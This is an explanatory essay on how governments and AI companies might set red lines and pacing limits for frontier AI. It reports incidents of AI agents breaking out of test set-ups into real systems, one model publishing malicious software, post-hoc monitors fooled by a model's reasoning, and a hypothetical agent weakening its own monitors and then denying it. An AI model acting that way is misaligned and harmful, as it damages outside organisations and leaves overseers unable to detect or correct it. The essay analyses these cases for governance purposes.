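Manheim was more concerned that a limit could be unfair even if no one cheats. Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and shorter tokens are easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. A limit of 0.68 per token would allow the first model and forbid the second.

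Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. They are right about the arithmetic. Dividing the total by characters instead of tokens would give these two models the same score, and Ivanov's comparison already used a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. But Manheim was complaining about the negotiation, because he thought a company acting in good faith would not leave its rivals to explain why a rule needs adjusting before it is fair.

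Agreeing on a text is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code, so The Rupture Brief describes the two scales as incomparable. Only the direction and pace of the curves can be compared. A common text would have to stay secret from every developer, because a model trained on it would predict it too well. An outside body would probably need to hold the text, run each company's model on it before post-training, and replace it periodically. Each time, the body would have to work out which value on the new text matched the old limit.

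### Is loss a break or a ruler?

No one has identified a natural break in loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, and people have linked particular values to abilities only in hindsight. It could become a shared measure if developers used the same units and text and let outsiders measure it. Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on common measures and raised the idea of evaluators based inside the companies. He would also track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

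Even if perplexity can be measured well, it might be the wrong thing to limit. Stein-Perlman argued that a slowdown has to limit AI research itself, because better methods keep accumulating while companies wait, and a rival that stole them could end the slowdown suddenly. He also doubted that anyone would soon find strong evidence that it was safe to resume, a problem for any limit tied to a safety milestone. He preferred caps on compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, because so much of the recent speed-up seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

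Like training compute, loss may work better as a filter than as a ban. A developer knows the loss before it starts post-training, often well before anyone can test the finished model. If companies had to report each drop in loss of, say, 0.03, evaluators could prepare new tests for a model that was likely to surprise them. Reinforcement learning would need a separate reporting rule, since o3 would not have triggered a report under this one.

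## Are lines based on what AI systems do clearer?

Few voters could judge whether a pretraining loss of 0.70 is too low, but most people understand what it means for an AI system to break into a computer without permission. Whether a break-in happened is a yes-or-no question, and investigators can often answer it from the computer's records, without any index of AI ability. Governments can also set the limit at zero break-ins, which is Schelling's "none".

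Stuart Russell has been a leading advocate of such lines. According to China Daily (2025), he told reporters that general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that safety is hard to define. People can still list some things they definitely don't want AI systems to do, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons.

Russell wants regulators to act before a violation occurs. In a statement to a US Senate forum, he argued that developers should have to demonstrate to regulators that their systems are safe. His World Economic Forum article suggests that they could do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Mathematical proof would be ideal. Systems should also shut down automatically if monitoring detects a violation.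 Russell and his co-authors think compliance should be difficult, because a line that developers could satisfy with a simple filter on a model's answers would do little to improve safety engineering.

Lines based on what AI systems do become somewhat less clear when developers must prove that a system won't cross them. A developer then has to forecast whether a system will break into a computer, rather than report whether it already has, and must base that forecast largely on tests. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 realistic tests and sees no break-in. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 break-ins in a million tasks. A regulator would have to decide what rate is low enough, which is again a matter of degree.

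### Acts, abilities and uses

Two public appeals have done the most to spread the idea of red lines for AI. One is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which 24 experts signed in March 2024 at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. According to AI Safety in China, the signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The statement's red lines cover autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Like Russell, the signatories wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross these lines.

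The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, they have not done so. The campaign's more than 300 prominent supporters include Jakub Pachocki, who later proposed limits based on perplexity. Its workshops repeatedly covered six subjects: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

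These lists mix three kinds of limit. Some items forbid an act by an AI system, some forbid systems with a certain ability, and others forbid people from using AI in a certain way. The same subject can appear under different headings:

| Subject | Beijing statement | World Economic Forum | Global Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Ability | Act | Ability |
| Breaking into computers | Ability | Act | Ability |
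| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Unclear | Act | Ability |
| Seeking power | Act | Not listed | Not listed |
| Posing as a human | Not listed | Act | Use |
| Surveillance | Not listed | Act | Use |
| Nuclear launch decisions | Not listed | Not listed | Use |

The Global Call defines AI behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which describes ability, not behaviour. The Beijing line on weapons is unclear because it forbids systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons, which could mean systems that have helped someone or systems that would help if asked.

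The type of limit determines who has to enforce it and when. A developer can test for an ability before releasing a model, but somebody has to monitor a running system to catch a forbidden act, and enforcing a limit on use means investigating its users. Two governments could therefore both agree to "no cyberattacks" and expect different things of each other. The Global Call's organisers accept that scientists and diplomats still have to work out the definitions, and they do not endorse any specific line.

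### What governments have prohibited so far

Existing law gives negotiators little to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in places such as the EU, Brazil, Japan and Kenya, but excludes the United States, China and military rules. It identifies 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern uses, 24 capabilities and 13 outcomes (specified harmful results). About half of the prohibitions on uses were in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities.

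This survey has no separate category for what AI systems themselves do. Schwab and colleagues considered sorting the prohibitions into behaviours and uses, but nearly all would have counted as uses, because legislatures mostly regulate what people and companies do. Only one prohibition addressed chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none addressed offensive hacking abilities.

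The rules also differ widely on the same danger. For example, four sets of rules on loss of control each have a different trigger. Ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates says that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and about switches that stop a system immediately. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. Under the EU's code of practice, developers commit not to proceed in some circumstances.

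Even a clear prohibition does little if nobody is looking for breaches. Schwab and colleagues found that 56 per cent of 127 prohibitions did not mention detecting breaches. Most of the others relied on the regulated party to monitor itself or did not name a monitor. By their percentages, only about eight named someone other than the regulated party. Absolute bans, which come closest to Schelling's "none", were the least likely to mention detection, and 27 of the 39 did not.

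### Break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records

Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how lines based on behaviour would work in practice. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed.

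In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

All four incidents crossed the World Economic Forum's line against breaking into computer systems. It is less clear that they crossed the Beijing line, which covers systems able to carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The Global Call's example concerns the release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, so a break-in during a pre-release test would not count.

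Anthropic itself decided that its models had gained unauthorised access. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed. Once Anthropic looked, it found the first three incidents within two days and published them within a week, but the earliest of these had happened in April. It disclosed the January incident in September, about eight months after it happened.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began the review. It later added monitoring, set stricter requirements for outside testing partners, and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. These were substantial steps, but Anthropic chose them after the event, and no red line had required them.

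### Does it matter what the model believed?

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) In September, it instead thought the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and had recklessly pursued the task. It also accepted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

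The three models that Anthropic studied in depth would pose different problems for a rule against knowingly attacking a real system:

- Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it.
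- An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in most replays it continued the attack.

A rule against any unauthorised break-in would avoid these questions, just as a speed limit applies to drivers who haven't looked at the speedometer. It would still depend on a clear record of what the operator had authorised, and none of Anthropic's instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise. The rule would also treat a model that used an open connection the same as one that broke out of a sealed environment. That seems acceptable if crossing the line leads to a report and an investigation, but it would be harder to justify if the developer faced a ban, because people would then have good reason to argue about intent.

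### The Medicare portal and a gap in the lists

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed the access controls on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This too crossed the line against breaking into computer systems. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. This time a government announced the breach. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it in late September and said that no personal information seemed to have been accessed at that stage.

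Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure, and Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that he ordered a forensic investigation. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) adds that the incident may have affected three other government systems. OpenAI may not have been the only cause of delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra too. The known harm was small, yet Albanese called the breach unacceptable without having to show that the agent was dangerous by any technical measure, which is an advantage of a line based on behaviour.

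Other acts would be harder to place on either side of a line. Suppose an AI agent took a routine instruction as permission to weaken the software that monitors it, then falsely denied doing so. If this happened inside the developer's own systems, probably only the developer could discover it and judge how serious it was.

Weakening the monitors would arguably be more worrying than reading some files on a statistics portal, because it would make later violations harder to notice. But none of the nine lines in the World Economic Forum article covers it. The Beijing line on deception is the closest. It concerns systems that can consistently mislead their designers about dangerous abilities or intentions, and one false denial wouldn't show that a system can do this.

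Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, argues that lists of forbidden cases will always have gaps like this, because people add new cases only after something goes wrong. Lee would instead set limits on what a model prioritises, measured by making it choose between values in thousands of scenarios. For example, Lee would treat it as a warning sign if a model ranked power in the top five of ten values. All seven models in the study ranked it ninth or tenth. This approach might give an earlier warning, but Lee acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well the rankings predict behaviour, and that the thresholds are only starting points based on seven models. Most people would also find such a score much harder to understand than a ban on a specific act.

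### When nobody notices

The 2026 incidents left records, but people took a long time to find them. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face break-in until well after others had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI. To check for more incidents of its own, Anthropic had to search about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely. Anthropic found no further cases as serious as the first four.

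Automatic monitoring can shorten the delay, but some monitors make the same mistakes as the model. Anthropic tested monitors that look for dangerous behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too wrongly concluded, from the model's reasoning, that the systems were simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this type of behaviour.

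A three-month delay matters little if an agent has read some non-public statistics and stopped, but much more if the violation can grow. If an escaped system doubled its number of copies every week, one copy would become about 8,000 in 13 weeks.

### What a crossed line is still good for

A behaviour-based line often comes too late to prevent the first violation, since the forbidden act may itself be the harm, but crossing it can still trigger a response that everyone agreed on beforehand. For example, governments could require a developer whose agent breaks into a computer to tell the victim within three days, suspend similar tasks and let in outside investigators. Anthropic did much of this voluntarily. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to inform Australia soon after learning of the Medicare breach, and any delay would have been a second, easily proved violation.

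A line based on what an AI system does works only if people can survive the first violation and repair the damage. They can recover from a break-in at a statistics portal, but they might not recover from an epidemic started with an AI system's help. For weapons, governments would still need strong safeguards or limits on what AI systems are able to do, however uncertain the tests of those abilities are.

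Small violations may also be early signs of larger ones. The Future Society says incidents can show that pressure is building towards a red line and where new lines are needed. At a later IDAIS meeting, scientists treated recent developments in cybersecurity as a warning about biological risks and loss of control, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

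Anthropic's experience partly supports this. It had reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, so there had been some warning. But its checks before release did not reveal how severe the problem had become. And, as Yudkowsky has argued, a model good enough at hiding its actions might give no warning, because people would see no small violations before a large one.

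An agreed response also has to leave developers with a reason to look for violations. Anthropic found its four incidents by voluntarily searching its own records. If every reported break-in led to a long suspension, a company could protect its business by checking less carefully. Regulators could reduce that temptation by punishing late or missing reports more severely than the break-ins, and by letting outside investigators search a sample of the records.

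## Can an arbitrary line hold?

A rule that gives companies three days to report a break-in could as easily give them two or four. Most proposed limits on AI contain a number that nobody can fully justify, but so do many limits that work well. People don't suddenly become wiser on their 18th birthday, and a car at 51 km/h is hardly more dangerous than one at 49. Britain lowered its age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1970, Japan lowered its from 20 to 18 in 2022, and courts in both countries could apply the new number as easily as the old one.

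### What keeps a speed limit in place

A speed limit holds partly because a legislature can impose it, and drivers who break it are fined even if they think a different limit would be more sensible. Governments have the same power over AI companies in their own countries, but no authority can impose a limit on both the United States and China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce limits inside the United States. But it also finds that the US government lacks the institutions to follow fast-moving AI research and coordinate a response. It wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, at least $84 million a year.

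Speed is also easy to measure, and small errors matter little because everyone can allow for them. Police in England and Wales usually take no action until a driver exceeds the limit by 10 per cent plus 2 miles an hour, so a limit of 30 is a stable limit of 35 in practice. In AI, inspectors can count days and chips fairly easily, but abilities are harder to measure.

Drivers also use the same roads for years, so saving a few minutes is rarely worth a lost licence. Rivals with no common authority have to rely mostly on repeated dealings like these to keep each other within a limit. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, suggests that AI companies might agree on a limit themselves once they all trusted the same risk assessments. Each could then relax or tighten its own limit in response to the others. But the arrangement would be fragile,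 since any leading company could abandon it and restart the race.

A simple model shows when such an agreement can last. Suppose two developers each earn 3 units a year while both keep to a limit. One that breaks it earns 5 that year, but its rival then breaks it too, and both earn 1 a year from then on. Each developer does better by keeping to the limit as long as each year has at least a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another. If breaking it yields a lead worth 21 units instead of 5, that chance must be at least 90 per cent. A developer that expects automated research to give it a decisive lead may therefore have little reason to value future dealings. A limit meant to prevent a catastrophe might also have to hold every time, unlike a speed limit, which survives millions of violations a day.

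### Fences on a slope

An arbitrary line may hold better if people agree on it early. The blogger Scott Alexander argued this in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, where he considers why anyone should refuse a harmless first step when they could take it and stop there. He imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to commit murder. One pill seems a bargain, but after taking it Gandhi finds the next one acceptable too, and eventually he is killing people.

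Gandhi could instead promise to stop after five pills. To bind himself to the promise, he could give his possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Five is an arbitrary number, but it works because Gandhi chooses it while he still has his original values and someone else enforces it after those values have changed. Without the friend, Gandhi would be tempted after five pills to draw a new line at ten.

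Alexander thought real slopes resemble his example when each change in the rules also changes people's opinion of what the rules should be. AI development plausibly fits, since every accepted release brings in revenue and customers that make the next one harder to refuse. Anthropic's old commitment to pause had no outside party to enforce it, and the company rewrote it. A law, or a contract with a large penalty, would be closer to Alexander's fence.

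Agreeing early also helps because people don't yet know how much they stand to lose from the line. IFP suggests that concrete thresholds for automated research could let people with different forecasts compromise. Someone who doubts that automation will speed up AI much should expect such a threshold to have little effect, so they have less reason to oppose it.

But people may oppose even a limit they like if they expect it to lead to a stricter one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* calls this an inefficiency because the best policy may fail if some of its natural supporters fear the political momentum it would create. A company that could accept a two-week wait might fight it because it expects two months next, and then a ban. To win over such a company, the limit has to look hard to tighten as well as hard to loosen, which is awkward when regulators need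 to adjust it as they learn more.

### The argument for stopping now

A fence after the fifth pill helps only if the first five are safe. If nobody knows where AI becomes dangerous, any line further along could be too late. "No further" is then the only stopping place that stands out, much as Schelling thought "none" stood out as a limit on poison gas.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see his own hand. He first compared Amodei's plans to slowing down to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 after reading the details. Häggström thinks the driver needs to stop the car. Manheim similarly thinks the right starting point is a full stop to all training until developers have agreed on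 rules.

Whether slowing down is enough depends on how far the driver can see. With a one-second reaction time on a dry road, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 28 metres from 50 and 13 metres from 30. A driver who can see 20 metres ahead is therefore safe at 30 km/h but not at 50, and one who can see nothing is not safe at any speed. Similarly, Häggström and Amodei disagree partly about how much warning AI developers would get. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, whereas today's models can teach them a lot. That is a good reason to expect some warning, but it may arrive late, since Anthropic took about seven months to discover a break-in by one of its own models.

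Stopping would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A long stop could be fatal for people who are ill now. Supporters of stopping can reply that losing some of these benefits to a delay is better than losing all of them to a catastrophe, but this is convincing only if a catastrophe is fairly likely.

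Rivals might also carry on. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. On that estimate, the United States could stop for a while without falling behind. A single company could not stop for as long without losing its position. Häggström thinks it should stop anyway, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Scott Alexander, although he argues for fences, has argued against having companies stop unilaterally.

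Uncertainty about the danger is an argument against a pause as well as for one. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out that people who don't know when the critical period will come can't time a pause for it. If they stop too early, they spend the pause on models that teach them relatively little, and learn nothing more about where the danger lies. The essay argues that caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or taxes, would be better. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) adds that halting and later resuming in a worse position would be a blunder.

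Finally, "no further" needs a definition. The AI Futures Project's version of a pause would make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, and auditors could check that they did. Companies could still stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. A cheaper model can reason for longer at the same price, so AI's useful abilities would keep improving slowly during the pause.

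### Plans with more than one line

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. IFP found the term vague enough to cover many different policies, and the plans of 2026 interpret it in very different ways:

- In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want successive limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits.
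- The speed limit that Amodei wants is a waiting period. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones. By law, the wait would start at 60 to 90 days.
- The cap on research compute that Stein-Perlman prefers comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. His second choice is a deployment lag, a delay before companies use new models in their own work.
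- The AI Futures Project would begin with a pause, then move to minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, or to a lag of perhaps nine months, and eventually to a cap on risk.
- IFP would set thresholds for automated research. If research crossed one, the government would encourage companies to shift resources to safety work or to spreading existing AI.

| Plan | What is measured | Who checks | Where discretion enters |
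|---|---|---|---|
| Successive limits | AI's ability relative to people, possibly by perplexity | Not named in the two main principles | Which safeguards are sufficient |
| Anthropic's wait | 14 days after training | Anthropic, with evaluators based inside it | Which models advance the frontier |
| Amodei's legal wait | 60 to 90 days at first | Evaluators inside companies, and an agency | Which models count, and how far to lengthen the wait |
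| Compute cap | Share of computing power spent on capabilities | Outside auditor | Which work improves capabilities |
| Minimum shares | For example, 70% for customers and 25% for safety | Outside auditors | What may stay unpublished, and when to change the shares |
| Nine-month lag | Age of the models used in AI research | Outside auditors | What counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | Estimated risk, about 1% a month | Several outside assessors | The whole estimate |
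| Research thresholds | Automation of research, with no number yet | CAISI would draft guidelines | Where the thresholds lie, and whether to act |

Altman and Brockman's plan leaves the most undecided. Altman said the limits could rise with confidence in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). If human capabilities include what people can do with AI's help, better AI would itself raise the limit on AI. The plan's principles also give no measure of when safeguards are good enough. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits, but that goes too far, since a demanding and independent test of the safeguards could hold developers back for years.

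A 14-day waiting period looks much clearer, because anyone can count the days. It is harder to decide which models have to wait. If a company compared each new version only with the one before, it could avoid the rule by improving in small steps. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, instead compares each version with the last model to complete a wait. Suppose a wait applies to any model at least 5 points better on some index, and each version gains 2. The third version is 6 points ahead of the last model that waited, so it has to wait. This is a sensible defence against avoiding the rule in small steps, though someone still has to choose the 5-point threshold. The waiting period would start when the company gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, which would make the start date easy to prove.

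Even then, an auditor would need to know that the company was not using the new model on unmonitored computers. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing plan short of switching off the chips needs audited accounts of computing power.

To produce these accounts, as Dean and Larsen describe them, a company would log every job its chips run, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In their example, 64 per cent goes to research on capabilities before the slowdown and 19 per cent afterwards. They admit that "capabilities" has no precise definition, and that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

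The AI Futures Project proposes a way to avoid part of the definition problem. Companies would have to publish almost all the work done in the safety share, so a company that used the share to improve its models would pay for all of the research and give the results to its competitors. Auditors would mainly check whether the company had published the work, which is much closer to a yes-or-no question, and would not have to decide whether it was really about safety. The drawback is that companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments, making the research less useful.

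The risk cap comes closest to limiting what people fear, but it relies entirely on judgment. It is also less strict than it sounds. If three companies each run a 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe every month, the chance that at least one does so within 18 months is about 42 per cent. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is enormously high compared with aviation standards, and offers the number as an example of what the United States might achieve without falling behind China. It also warns that a government could abuse the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a compute limit that applied equally to all companies.

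IFP's thresholds have an "if-then" form, but crossing one would only trigger consideration of a response, so companies and politicians could have the whole argument again at that point.

### Does a speed limit avoid the problem?

A limit on speed can be set without knowing where the danger begins, but somebody still has to choose the speed. Gould and Bostock tested Amodei's numbers in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), they report that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. The 60-day wait yields about two days of delay for each day of waiting. If that ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would take a wait of nearly six months.

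The effect is small because research doesn't stop during the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a reactor's control rod, but it delays only the newest model, and the company continues its research with a slightly older one. A compute cap slows research at once. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their blog post on the plan (2026), they call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo slightly prefer caps but would ideally combine them with lags, because lags matter more later, when each new model speeds up research more.

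A rate limit moves much of the arbitrariness into the choice of rate, as these estimates show. But there is often a better reason to choose a particular rate than a particular stopping point. If evaluators need 60 days to test a model properly, a 14-day wait is too short, wherever the cliff is. People can also correct the rate as they learn how long testing takes. However, a rate limit doesn't set a stopping point, so a company that obeys it will still pass every dangerous level eventually unless another rule stops it.

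Whether a limit holds also depends on which way officials can adjust it. Under Amodei's proposed law, an agency could lengthen the initial wait substantially, and Anthropic's own wait could also grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Altman and Brockman's limits are meant to rise, so developers would have a reason to argue for the next increase as soon as they won the last one. A legal minimum wait would be harder to shorten, because a company would have to get the law changed.
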